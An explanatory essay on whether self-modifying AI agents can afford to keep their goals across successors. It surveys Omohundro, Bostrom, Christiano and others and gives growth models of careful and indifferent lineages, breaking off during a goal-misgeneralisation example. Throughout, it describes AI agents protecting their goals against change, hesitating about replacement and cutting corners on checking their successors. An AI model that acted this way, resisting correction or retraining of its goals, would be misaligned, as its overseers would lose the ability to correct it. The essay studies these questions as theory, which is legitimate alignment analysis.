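# The Cost of Preserving Goals Through AI Self-Modification, and Whether It Decides Cumulative Value Drift

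## Goals, successors and why an agent would want to keep its goals

In the theory of artificial intelligence, goal preservation means making a successor that pursues the same goals as its maker. Any AI system that can rewrite its own program or build its replacement faces this problem. Each step may make the system more capable, but a design mistake or someone's interference may also change what it tries to achieve. Much of the early writing on the subject was about whether a capable AI would try to keep its goals, and the usual answer was yes. Less is settled about how much growth, time or computation an AI has to give up to keep its goals, and what happens to those goals if the sacrifice is large.

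### Terms

Suppose an AI runs a large public library. It buys books, decides which to repair and which to discard, lends them out and answers readers' questions. It is an agent, which in this field usually means a system that picks the actions most likely to bring about some outcome. Its goals, or values (used interchangeably here), are the outcomes its choices tend to bring about across situations. If its choices in a flood, under a budget cut, or when a donor wants a shelf cleared tend to keep as many books as possible readable and available to readers, then that is its goal, whether or not any line of its program states it. Saying the AI "wants" this is shorthand for the tendency and implies no feeling.

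The definition covers situations that have not come up yet, so two systems can behave the same way for ten years without a flood and still have different goals, because they would act differently when one came.

Now the library AI designs its replacement. It might modify its own software or hardware, which is called self-modification, or write a new system from scratch and hand over the catalogue. The difference matters little for most purposes, because either way a different program makes the choices from then on. The system that acts after the change is the successor, and one step from an agent to its successor is a generation. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously.

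Drift is a change in goals from one generation to the next that the earlier agent would not have approved. If the new system moves half the budget from print to audio because many readers' eyesight is failing, and the old system would have done the same with the same information, there is no drift. But if the new system tries to maximise the number of loans and pulps every book that nobody has borrowed for five years, that is drift, because the old system would have refused to install it if it had foreseen the pulping. A trustee who looked only at the rising loan figures would still see an improvement.

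### Why most goals give a reason to preserve themselves

The best-known argument comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he described several "drives", tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracted them. He argued that one of these drives leads almost all such systems to protect their utility functions. A utility function is a formula that expresses a goal by giving every possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is.

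His example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist alters its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. The altered agent destroys the books the original agent worked to keep, which is worse than if it had only stopped collecting them. This outcome is so bad by the original agent's values that such systems "will go to great lengths to protect their utility functions", according to a passage Tomasik quotes in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*

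An agent judges its options by the goals it has now, since it has no others to judge by. Modifying itself is one such option, with unusually long-lasting consequences. Omohundro explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, that a more efficient algorithm benefits the agent for its whole future, and a subtle change of goals does damage for just as long. The agent therefore compares successors by how much each would do for its present goals. Among equally capable successors, the one that shares those goals will normally do the most.

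Let *U* be the agent's present utility function and *V* the one its successor would pursue. The agent values the successor at E[*U* | the successor pursues *V*], the amount of *U* it expects if the successor pursues *V*. With abilities held fixed, this is normally highest when *V* = *U*. The reasoning does not depend on whether *U* concerns books, chess or money, so the conclusion covers most goals.

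The same reason for preserving goals applies to goals that nobody should welcome. An agent that has changed from loving books to wanting to burn them has the same reason to protect its new goal as it had to protect the old one. Greater intelligence would not necessarily bring the old goal back. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a highly intelligent agent could still want to burn books. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends the thesis as a claim about what is possible, and does not estimate how often a particular method of building successors would go wrong.

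How much a goal change matters to the agent depends on what the changed successor would do. Suppose the present library AI achieves 100 points a year by its own utility function. By the same measure, a faithful replacement would achieve 150, and a replacement that cares only about loan figures would achieve 40. Let *p* be the replacement's fidelity, here the probability that it has kept its maker's goals. Installing it has a higher expected score than keeping the present AI when 150*p* + 40(1 − *p*) > 100, so *p* has to exceed about 55%. If the unfaithful replacement would instead burn books and achieve −500 points, *p* has to exceed about 92%. The agent's reason to preserve its goals can therefore be stronger or weaker. A large enough gain in ability can outweigh some risk to the goals, although the same gain would let a successor with bad goals do more damage.

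Omohundro extended the argument to several generations of self-modification. Designers may leave an AI's first goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. An agent with some ability to predict the effects of its actions will realise that its future versions will modify themselves too, and that it should make its present goals clear if those later changes are to serve them. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves in detail and clarify their goals before changing anything.

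Bostrom called the same idea goal-content integrity. He placed it among the aims that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, alongside survival, better thinking and more resources. His version is more careful in one respect because it covers only final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. The library AI will revise its opening hours, suppliers and shelving scheme whenever it learns something, and would serve its final goal poorly if it didn't. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like those people feel. Few would say people have a drive to file tax returns, although filing them is useful to people with very different aims.

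Bostrom thought that, for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than survival. People tend to put survival first because it is usually one of their final goals. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine doesn't have the same stake in one particular body. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives an extreme example in which, of two AIs with the same goals, the less capable one might decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take charge. By this reasoning, the library AI has no objection to retirement itself.

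The library AI may still have a reason to hesitate about being replaced. A later text on Omohundro's website, *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), concludes that even a system with many copies of itself will usually want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to its utility function than of the copies' commitment. On this account, much of the library AI's apparent attachment to itself would disappear if it could be sure that its successor would be as committed to its goals.

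### When an agent has reason to change its goals

Neither writer claimed that the rule holds without exception. Omohundro listed three odd cases and observed that they all arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world. The argument for preservation depends on the assumption that a goal affects the world only through the choices of the agent that has it. But a stored goal also takes up space, and other agents may be able to read it or may care what it contains.

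Bostrom lists four cases, which overlap with Omohundro's. The first is social signaling. If the library AI wants to borrow rare manuscripts from other libraries, and they can inspect its goals, it may gain by adopting the return of loans as a final goal and letting them confirm the change. Omohundro credited a harsher version to Carl Shulman, in which an agent adds a taste for costly retribution to its utility function and reveals it to deter attackers. Second, others may have preferences about the agent's goals. The city council may want a library AI that cares about children's literature, and the AI may have reason to satisfy the council or to frustrate it. Third, an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Omohundro gives a deliberately strange example, in which a utility function rewards the agent for every moment that the function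 stored inside it has the value zero, so the agent does best by rewriting the function.

Bostrom's last case concerns storage. If part of an agent's utility function takes a lot of memory or processing, and the situation it applies to will almost certainly never arise, the agent has reason to delete that part. For example, the library AI might have detailed preferences about the care of papyrus scrolls even though it owns no scrolls and doesn't expect to acquire any.

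These cases refute the stronger claim that a rational agent never alters its goals, but they do less damage to the argument itself. In each of them the agent changes its goals because its present goals favour the change, so the result is not drift in the sense defined above. The storage case goes further than the others, because the agent weighs part of its goal against the resources needed to keep it and gives that part up. Omohundro thought such a case was unlikely to matter much in practice, but he considered only the resources needed to store a goal, and storage may be the least demanding part of keeping one.

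The argument that an agent would want to keep its goals is harder to apply to humans. Bostrom noted that people often seem content to let their values shift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. Someone who decides to have a child may predict that they will come to love the child for its own sake, even if they are not particularly fond of children when they decide. Bostrom suggested several ways to explain this as a change that the person's earlier values endorse, but the example is still a reason not to apply the argument to every intelligent creature. The argument fits best where an agent has fairly definite goals, can foresee what a change would do to them, and chooses accordingly.

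### Wanting to keep a goal, being able to, and being able to afford it

If the library AI fits the description and wants a successor that will look after the books, it may still not know how to make one. Tomasik, an essayist who has written at length on the far future, accepts that such agents have a strong incentive to preserve their goals, but he leans towards thinking that preservation is hard. One of his reasons is that a complex system's goals may not be stored in any particular place. If the library AI consists of hundreds of interacting parts, and its care for old books comes out of the way they interact, there may be no formula to copy into the replacement. Another reason is that a less capable system has trouble judging a more capable one, so the library AI may not understand why its replacement handles rare books the way it does.

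Wanting to keep a goal does not guarantee being able to keep it. Tomasik cites marriage vows, corporate bylaws and mission statements as human attempts to preserve goals, but societies' values have still drifted, partly because humans cannot copy themselves exactly or restore an earlier brain state. Software can do both, which should make its goals easier to preserve. But software is also easy to edit, and Tomasik expects that without vigorous efforts at preservation, general-purpose AI could make goals drift faster than they do among humans.

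Suppose the library AI does have a method that works, which is to run the replacement in a single branch for three years, under close watch, through staged floods and budget cuts. This is a form of verification, which means finding out by proof, test or inspection whether a successor has the intended goals. The three years are part of the preservation cost, the growth, time or computation that an agent gives up to keep its goals in its successor. A library with no rival can wait that long, but if the library across the river replaces its system every six months, the AI may know how to preserve its goals and still not have time to do it. Tomasik mentions this competitive pressure in a single sentence, as something that several AIs in one world might face.

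An agent may want to keep its goals without having a method for doing so or the resources the method requires. Omohundro's phrase "great lengths" describes how much an agent would be willing to give up to keep its goals, not whether that would be enough or whether a method exists. Anyone who concludes from his argument that advanced AIs will have stable goals has assumed both. Goals can also drift across a line of agents that all wanted to keep them, so drift doesn't prove that the agents lacked that desire. The case that agents would want to keep their goals is fairly strong, at least for agents that plan ahead with definite goals. Most of the uncertainty is about whether they could do it and what resources it would take.

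### How far AI systems build their successors today

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the work, and that Claude worked fully autonomously in none of the areas measured. The figures are self-reported, and a Claude model rated the level of automation, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) notes. In November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI use. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that staff used the models mainly as assistants. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI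 R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might soon be able to.

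A library AI that designs its replacement alone is still hypothetical, but two questions about it are worth settling before it exists. The first is whether preserving goals takes few resources relative to the speed an agent could gain by neglecting them. The second is whether the answer to the first determines if goals erode over the generations.

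## The argument that competition erodes goals, and the premise about cost

Suppose the fast-moving AI in the library across the river accepts any successor that gets more done. It is then an indifferent agent, a competitor that doesn't select successors for their goals and so has no preservation cost. It will be six replacements ahead by the time the careful library AI finishes its first trial. If the two libraries depend on the same donors, the careful AI's library may shrink, however well that AI chooses its successors.

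The general worry is about lineages, a lineage being an agent together with its successors, their successors and so on. Lineages that take trouble over their goals might lose ground to lineages that don't, until most resources belong to systems with goals that no earlier agent would have approved. The argument has five steps:

1. Agents with some goals gain resources faster than agents with others.
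2. A patient agent can make up for having less competitive goals. It copies the best strategy it can find, gathers resources as fast as anyone, and spends them on its own goals later.
3. This works only if the agent's goals survive in every successor it makes in the meantime, and if keeping them there costs nothing.
4. Keeping them there does cost something, and an agent that is content with any powerful successor avoids the cost.
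5. So for as long as competition continues, resources move towards agents that care less about what their successors want.

The argument begins with the claim that competition favours certain goals. One objection is that a patient agent can compete equally well with any goal. The premise about cost is a reply to that objection.

The person who put the argument in this form gave a probability of more than 30% that competition will continue to shape the goals of powerful agents indefinitely, and concluded that this was at least about as likely as the alternatives. In one alternative, a single AI takes over and fixes its goals permanently. In the other, many AIs pass on their goals perfectly, so the initial mix of goals lasts forever. The probability is a personal judgement rather than a calculated estimate.

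### Whether some goals compete better than others

In the short run they clearly do. An agent that values hard work will probably gather more than an agent that values leisure.

Some goals may also be easier to pass on to a successor. An AI that wants as many loans as possible can test a successor by counting loans. The library AI wants its books looked after in floods and budget cuts that haven't happened yet, which is much harder to test. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is consistent with this difference, because some of the minds it allows for may find it harder than others to design successors that share their goals.

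Some people go further and conclude that enough competition leaves nothing except the pursuit of resources. The AI researcher Beren Millidge disputed this in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He pointed out that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean with few distinct habitats, yet no single species has displaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, any species that specialises in countering it does well, a pattern biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge also argued that competition produced kindness, anger at cheats and much of human morality, because a group that cooperates is far stronger than individuals who fight each other.

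He expected cooperative values to emerge only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that several of them together can restrain one. They must be able to gain from trade, communicate, and remember who cheated. Their ability to calculate must also be limited, because an agent that could work out exactly when cheating would benefit it would have no use for a general rule against cheating. AIs might not meet these conditions. Some may be far more powerful than others, and an AI that cares only about paperclips and one that cares only about staplers have less to trade than two humans with many interests.

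Even if Millidge is right, that gives the library AI only limited reason to expect its goals to survive. Competition might produce a varied world of cooperative agents, none of which cares about old books. Millidge was asking whether humans would recognise the values that come out of competition, and they could recognise those values even if a particular agent had lost its own goals completely.

### Copying the winning strategy

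An agent with uncompetitive goals can behave for a long time as if it had competitive ones. The library AI could chase loan figures, court donors and buy up small libraries, then put all its resources into conservation once its position is secure. The best-known defence of this idea is Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (paulfchristiano, 2019). Christiano assumes that for any strategy an AI with unwanted goals could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to use it for, which matters because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run. For example, if the AI makes money, humans can have their own AI make money the same way and pay it into a different account.

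He starts with a world in which humans control 99% of resources and an AI with unwanted goals controls 1%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good at acquiring influence as the AI, by symmetry each group should end up with about as much as the AI, so humans would keep 99%.

The symmetry argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. A unit-sum game divides a fixed total among its players, and it is symmetric if no player starts in a special position. Taylor found good general strategies for majority coalitions and proved that smaller coalitions don't always have one. In her counterexample, each player picks one of *k* actions, and the players who picked the most popular action share the prize. A majority coalition that settles on an action at random always wins. An outsider has a 1/*k* chance of picking the same action, so with 100 actions the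 outsiders together get at most 1% of the prize on average, even if they make up nearly half the players. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing to a careful lineage that starts out as a minority, though such a lineage may do well enough in a less hostile game.

paulfchristiano himself listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail.

| Failure | Why others can't copy the advantage | His assessment |
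| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alignment | People can build powerful AIs but can't give them the goals they choose | The most important failure |
| Drift between human generations | Later people want different things from earlier people | The main failure historically, but he worries about it perhaps ten times less than about other drift |
| Other alignment problems | Effective institutions may be easier to build around some values, such as short-term metrics | Real, but smaller than AI alignment |
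| Human fragility | Rivals can threaten the living people whose wishes define the goal | Storing people for later revival would work, and almost certainly won't be necessary |
| Persuasion as fragility | Rivals can change what those people want | Isolation would prevent it, but people may refuse to live that way |
| Asymmetric persuasion | A simple ideology may win converts more easily than subtle values | More important than fragility |
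| Bargaining | A small group can threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half | Could be a big deal |
| Recklessness | Agents that don't mind a catastrophe can take risks that others avoid | Not a big deal |
| Coordination | Agents with simple, explicit goals may form coalitions more easily | Probably not a big problem |
| Simulations | Part of a civilisation's influence may run through simulated worlds | Strange, but no obvious failure |
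| Other preferences | People spend on the present while an AI invests everything in the future | Mostly a one-time advantage |

The entries on AI alignment and on human generations both discuss handing goals to a successor. Alignment means giving an AI the goals its makers intend, so it is goal preservation with people as the makers. If every powerful AI wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for anyone who wanted paperclips but useless to everyone else. He was fairly relaxed about handing over to later human generations, partly because present values are the result of earlier generations giving way. He also thought that machines may make most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to the next generation optional. This assumes that the machines can keep their goals.

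His low estimate for recklessness doesn't settle the matter either. He was thinking mainly of technologies that could cause extinction, and reasoned that someone trying to kill everyone is more likely to succeed than someone is to do it by accident. An agent that takes care to avoid extinction can still be careless about what its successors want.

In his post, paulfchristiano concluded that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, and he treated its failures as a list of risks to examine. Wei Dai was less satisfied, and argued in a comment that people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that goes along with its users' mistakes would then do worse than a rival that has no users to defer to.

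Copying fails in another way against an agent that values growth for its own sake, which some writers on the far future compare to a locust. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn everything there to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would destroy what it came for by doing the same. Two agents with uses for the galaxy could agree not to race, since both would gain, but the locust is already doing what it likes best and has no reason to agree. Whether such waste would win depends on unknown facts about space travel and warfare. Imagining a rival that beats a given agent is also much easier than showing that anyone would build it.

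### Who avoids the cost

An indifferent agent does not need such an unusual preference for growth. It can have roughly the same goals as other agents and skip checking whether its successor shares them. The library AI can copy nearly everything else its rival does, but if it also skips this check, its successor may not value books or use the gains to promote them.

Besides the work of testing new designs, preserving goals can mean giving up opportunities. An agent that is unsure whether its copies will keep its goals has a reason to make fewer of them, and an agent that fears new experiences will change its goals has a reason to learn less. Some people give away money while they are young because they fear they will later stop wanting to, so they lose the chance to invest it and give more. Some colonies that broke with their founding countries became very influential, but a country determined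 to avoid such breaks would have founded fewer colonies.

The record of human societies is weak evidence about software. The most powerful societies today aren't the ones that police their members' values most strictly, which could mean that strictness is a disadvantage. But these societies differ in many other ways, people often flee strict ones when they can, and some human values are innate.

An agent that doesn't care about its successors' goals can also lose resources. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved, By Humans or AI* (2022) includes a story about an AI that wants paperclips and its rivals, the "YOLOids", which barely care what their successors want. The YOLOids gain ground quickly, but many of their successors don't work at all. Others might work and then attack the system that made them. Even a careless agent has to test whether a successor is competent, and the same test can reveal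 the successor's goals. For example, a staged flood in the library shows whether the new system can cope with water and which books it saves first. The careful agent's competitive disadvantage is therefore the extra resources it uses, minus what its rival loses through failures and fights. That difference could be small, and it could even favour the careful agent.

It is also unclear where indifferent agents would come from. By the same reasoning that led Omohundro to expect agents to protect their goals, an agent that wants paperclips has no reason to build a successor that might pursue any goal. But humans might build an indifferent agent, deliberately or by accident. Drift could also produce one, because some successors whose goals drift will care less about further drift than their makers did.

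### How a small cost accumulates

A simple model illustrates how much a small difference in growth could matter. Its numbers are not estimates.

Two lineages start with equal resources. In each generation the indifferent lineage multiplies its resources by *g*, and the careful lineage multiplies its own by (1 − *c*)*g*, where *c* is the part of its growth it gives up to preserve its goals. After *n* generations the careful lineage has (1 − *c*)ⁿ times as much as its rival, whatever the value of *g*. Its share of the total is

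(1 − *c*)ⁿ / (1 + (1 − *c*)ⁿ).

| Cost to the careful lineage | Share after 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% per generation | 50% | 48% | 27% |
| 1% per generation | 47% | 27% | 0.004% |
| 10% per generation | 26% | 0.003% | practically nothing |
| Half its resources, once | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The last row is the important comparison. For the first few dozen generations, a lineage that loses half of everything once is worse off than one that loses 1% of its growth in every generation. But the first lineage keeps a third of the total permanently, while losing any fixed percentage of growth in every generation eventually reduces a lineage's share to almost nothing.

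Indifferent agents can start with fewer resources and still catch up. If they begin with 1% of resources and the careful lineage gives up 1% of its growth per generation, they draw level after about 457 generations. If it gives up 10%, they draw level after about 44.

Much therefore depends on whether the cost recurs. An optimist can argue that most of it comes only once, because after an AI works out how to transfer its goals and writes them down in a form that is easy to check, every later upgrade is nearly trivial. An AI with the energy of a star could check each successor ten times over using only a tiny share of its resources. A pessimist can reply that the problem grows with the systems. A superintelligent AI could probably check a mind of human ability in minutes, but its successor will be more capable than it is, perhaps with an unfamiliar design. *Alignment Might Never Be Solved,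 By Humans or AI* includes a claim of this kind in its author's reply to a commenter, which says that the cost as a fraction of total resources might stay above zero for a long time.

If the cost falls with experience, rather than occurring only once or staying constant, the careful lineage's long-run share depends on how fast it falls. If *c* starts at 10% and halves in each generation, the share settles at about 45%. If *c* is 10% in the first generation, half of that in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the share is about 37% after 100 generations and 19% after a million, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. The lineage keeps a lasting share only if the costs of all its generations add up to a finite total. An optimist therefore needs the cost to fall fast enough as AIs get better at preserving their goals, although the share shrinks so slowly in the second case that the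 loss might not matter to anyone for a very long time.

### The price of a delay

Careful checking takes time as well as other resources. In the same story, the paperclip AI has an excellent way to check its successor, but it takes two days. The AI then discovers the YOLOids and calculates that it will fall behind permanently unless it releases the successor within two hours. It runs a shorter check and accepts the risk. It had enough computing power for the full check, but would have missed too much growth while waiting.

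Suppose both lineages in the model double their resources each generation, and checking makes the careful lineage's generations 5% longer. When its rival has completed 100 generations, the careful lineage has completed about 95.2, so it is nearly five doublings behind and holds about 3.6% of their combined resources. If checking lengthens a generation by only 0.1%, the careful lineage is a tenth of a doubling behind and holds about 48%.

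The faster resources grow, the further a given delay sets a lineage back. If resources grew tenfold in each generation, the 5% delay would leave the careful lineage with about 0.002%. Delay therefore does the most harm during rapid change, when successors are also likely to differ most from their makers and to need the most checking. Research done in advance could shorten the wait. But if each jump in ability comes with a new kind of design, some of the research can't begin until the design exists, and rivals who don't need the results can deploy at once.

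### Worth paying for, and affordable

An agent that learns it will lose ground by being careful might conclude that it shouldn't bother. That would often be a mistake. Let fidelity here be the fraction of a lineage's resources that stays with faithful successors from one generation to the next, and assume that whatever drifts away never comes back. Care is then worth paying for when

(1 − *c*) × fidelity with care > fidelity without care.

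If the cost is 1% and fidelity is 99.9% with care and 95% without it, the left side is about 0.989 and the right side is 0.95, so care is clearly worthwhile. After 100 generations against an equal indifferent rival, the careful lineage's share has fallen from 50% to 27%, but about nine tenths of that share still serves the original goals, which is 24% of all resources. Without care, the lineage would have kept its 50% share, but only 0.6% of it would still serve those goals. That is 0.3% of all resources, about an eightieth of the amount preserved with care.

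Yet the careful lineage has lost almost half its share. For care to be sustainable in competition, the lineage must also hold its share against agents that never cared about fidelity, and in this model it cannot do that forever at any positive *c*. A lineage that would accept a 40% share after 100 generations can bear a cost of about 0.4% per generation, or about 4% if only ten generations lie ahead. Preserving goals can therefore be worth its cost even when faithful agents lose share.

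The person who set out the five-step argument also claimed that competition does not necessarily favour the highest possible fidelity. Agents whose successors resemble them have more descendants like themselves, which favours high fidelity, but resources spent on fidelity are not available for growth. Suppose a lineage has 90% fidelity without giving up any growth, and every tenfold cut in its error rate lowers its growth by another 0.5%. Raising fidelity to 99% is easily worthwhile, and so is raising it to 99.9%, where faithful resources grow fastest. Growth times fidelity is then about 0.989 of the growth of a rival that spends nothing on fidelity. Going on to 99.99% lowers the figure to 0.985, because the lineage gives up another 0.5% of growth to prevent an error of less than 0.1%.

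The example assumes that each improvement requires the same sacrifice. If perfect fidelity required no sacrifice, competition would favour it. The best level of fidelity may also vary with circumstances. It is probably lower where there are plenty of unclaimed resources, or where a new kind of design promises large gains, because speed matters more there. The argument's proponent offered this last idea as pure speculation.

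### What the model leaves out

The race may last far fewer than a hundred generations. A hundred doublings multiply resources by about 10³⁰, and growth may hit physical limits long before that. AIs may also run out of useful ways to redesign themselves. If the race ends after 20 generations, a cost of 1% leaves the careful lineage with 45% of the total, and a cost of 10% leaves it with 11%. It could then check its successors as slowly as it liked. Expansion into space might keep the race going for much longer, since nobody could easily supervise those at the edge of the expansion.

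The model also leaves out whether a larger lineage can take what a smaller one has, so any confident prediction about the effects of a 1% cost needs an assumption about how easily the smaller one can defend itself. At that cost, the careful lineage nearly doubles in every generation even while its share falls. If it can defend its holdings with few resources, it may end up with more than enough for its goals, and its main loss is the new territory that others reach first. If attack is easier than defence, a rival with a modest lead might seize everything, and even a careful lineage with a 45% share would be in danger.

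Trade could offset the cost of preserving goals, or even turn it into a net gain. An agent that lends money to another agent, or signs a long contract with it, will be dealing with that agent's successors before the contract ends. It has reason to prefer a partner whose successors will still want to honour the agreement, and may offer that partner better terms. If others can see the care a lineage takes to preserve its goals, these terms could make up for some or all of the resources it uses for checking. An agent that is indifferent to whether its goals persist would find it hard to promise that its successors will honour an agreement.

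Finally, the lineages in the model never interfere with each other. paulfchristiano doubted that a large coalition of humans would have to rely on copying its rivals, because a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful. If careful agents hold most of the resources early on, they could forbid careless replacement, or tax it until it gives no advantage. The growth arithmetic would then mainly determine how long they can wait before acting. If their resources shrink by 10% relative to their rivals' each generation, a 99% share falls below half within 44 generations.

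## What keeping a goal costs: copying, restating and checking it

The growth model uses one number, *c*, for the whole cost of preserving a goal. In practice, that cost covers several tasks, and the careful library AI does some of them far more often than others.

| Cost | What the agent gives up | How often it pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Storing and copying the goal | Memory, transmission and a little computation | For every copy, but very little each time |
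| Restating the goal in a new design | Research, and any part of the goal that the restatement leaves out | Once for each new kind of design |
| Verifying the result | Computation and tests | For every changed successor, though methods may carry over |
| Waiting for verification | The growth it would have had with the successor already at work | Whenever a check delays the handover |
| Rejecting what it can't verify | The extra ability of the rejected design | Until it finds a way to check that design |

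Verifying and waiting are separate costs because more computers speed up some checks but not others. Suppose the library AI wants to be 95% sure that its replacement will mishandle fewer than one flood in a hundred. The replacement would have to handle about 300 simulated floods, drawn at random from the kinds it will face, without a mistake. To be equally sure of fewer than one in a thousand, the AI would need about 3,000. With enough computers it can run all the simulations at once, so the stricter test takes ten times the computation and hardly any more time. But to find out whether readers still trust the replacement after three years, it has to wait three years.

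The last cost is the growth an agent gives up by rejecting designs it can't check, which is easy to overlook because the agent spends nothing. Suppose the best design the library AI can check would multiply its resources by 1.5, and the best design of any kind would multiply them by 1.8. If it insists on checking, it ends up with a sixth less than a rival that doesn't. If the two start out equal and face this choice once, the library AI's lineage ends up with about 45% of their combined resources. If every generation faces the same choice, that share falls to about 14% after ten generations, even if the checks use no resources.

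### Copying instructions across the universe

A detailed thought experiment from 2012 supports the view that preserving a goal can require giving up almost nothing. Two neighbouring civilisations start colonising an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians copy the Locusts' strategy, travelling at close to top speed until they reach the farthest galaxies within range, and only then use resources to create happy lives.

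For this to work, the goal has to last the whole journey. Both civilisations would send out self-replicating probes, which stop at a star, build more probes and launch them towards the next one. Each probe needs an AI, astronomical records for navigation and a store of technical knowledge, perhaps many exabytes of data. Instructions to turn to welfare at the end might add one part in a billion, and a billionth of an exabyte is a gigabyte, enough for a thousand novels in plain text.

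A probe's engines, fuel and shielding might weigh orders of magnitude more than its data, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had covered 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Meteorite impacts and uneven gaps between stars would matter far more. The figures are guesses, but even if the slowdown were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would trail by only 10,000 light-years, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

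Falling behind the Locusts by a trillionth of the distance travelled wouldn't matter to the Eudaimonians, because the universe is expanding. Distant galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, so probes can only ever reach those within a few billion light-years, and over that distance the gap stays too small to matter. In an endless universe without this limit, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them.

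The same limit reduces waste. Early on, the Eudaimonians would burn resources for speed much as the Locusts do, because reaching more galaxies leaves more for happy lives later. Extra speed gains them less as the reachable galaxies fill up, and they have no reason to burn the last ones at all. A programmer could build this patience into a probe, though few people have it.

Copying errors needn't add much either. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report on whether advanced AI could keep institutions stable for millions of years, describes what it takes to prevent them. The simplest method is to store several copies and use the majority value for each bit. If each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, three copies give a wrong majority about three times in a trillion, and five copies about once in 10¹⁷. More efficient codes can make errors in a long message arbitrarily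 rare using only a fixed multiple of the original storage.

Reliable computation takes a little more. With error correction, a program of *w* operations needs roughly *w* log *w* operations, so a program with a trillion operations needs only about a third more redundancy per operation than one with a billion. These methods assume that errors are independent, so an agent would also keep copies far apart in case a meteor destroyed a whole computer.

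All of this concerns copying, because the probes that arrive run the same program as the probes that left. If the probes at the frontier adopted a new kind of AI every thousand light-years, someone would have to work out what the gigabyte of instructions meant for each new design. The thought experiment also allows for probes that carry only an order to obey later messages from home. That would shorten the instructions, but a redesigned probe would still have to recognise home and want to obey it. We can therefore infer very little from the estimate of a trillionth about how hard it would be to build a new kind of mind with the same goal.

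### An exact copy on faster hardware

If the library AI moves, with no other change, to a machine that runs it a thousand times faster, it has nothing to restate and can verify the transfer by comparing two files. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) considers better hardware a relatively low-risk kind of self-improvement, though not entirely safe. He compares it to running a human brain as software at very high speed. The faster brain would solve problems differently from the original and would struggle to handle objects in a world that seemed so slow.

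During a reader's one-minute question, the faster library AI would have to fill the equivalent of nearly 17 hours of thinking at its old speed. Its program would be the same, but it would spend most of its time in situations the old system never met. A comment under *Value drift threat models*, an essay on how goals might erode as AIs build successors, points out that a rapid, permanent change of environment can put values at risk even if nobody builds a different agent.

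The copy will also keep learning. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but as *AGI and Lock-in* notes, a program that runs correctly can still change its own goals in response to what it learns. So even if the design never changes, the agent may need to keep retesting its copies, or keep resetting them to an earlier state and losing what they have learned since.

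An AI that gives its successor an exact copy of its goal can create a rival if the original keeps running. In Salib's example, an AI has an objective function, the formula that scores it during training, which gives it credit only for paperclips it makes itself. It installs a copy of this function in a more capable AI, which then gets credit only for the paperclips the new AI makes. The first AI has built a stronger competitor for the same resources, one that could make more paperclips by getting rid of its maker.

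This happens because the text contains something like the word "my", which refers to a different system in each copy. To pass on exactly the same goal, the first AI would have to change the text so that it named the first AI. Salib notes that the two AIs' goals would also always agree if the function credited both for every paperclip in the universe. He still expects most goals to refer to the agent itself, because a developer who rewarded an AI whenever anyone anywhere made a paperclip would teach it very little. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the same problem for software copies of human brains, each of which might pursue its own happiness. An agent that can read and edit its goal can make the correction in moments, but many agents may lack that ability.

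### A smaller model that imitates the original

Now suppose the library AI makes a cheaper version of itself for forty small branches by training a smaller model on its past decisions until the two agree almost every time. The smaller model never receives the goal as text, so training has to recover the goal from examples, and many different goals fit the same examples.

Salib describes an experiment that shows the difficulty. Researchers trained an AI in a virtual environment by rewarding it only for opening locked chests, each of which used up one key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was useful. The researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before it opened the last chest, even though it could use only half of them.

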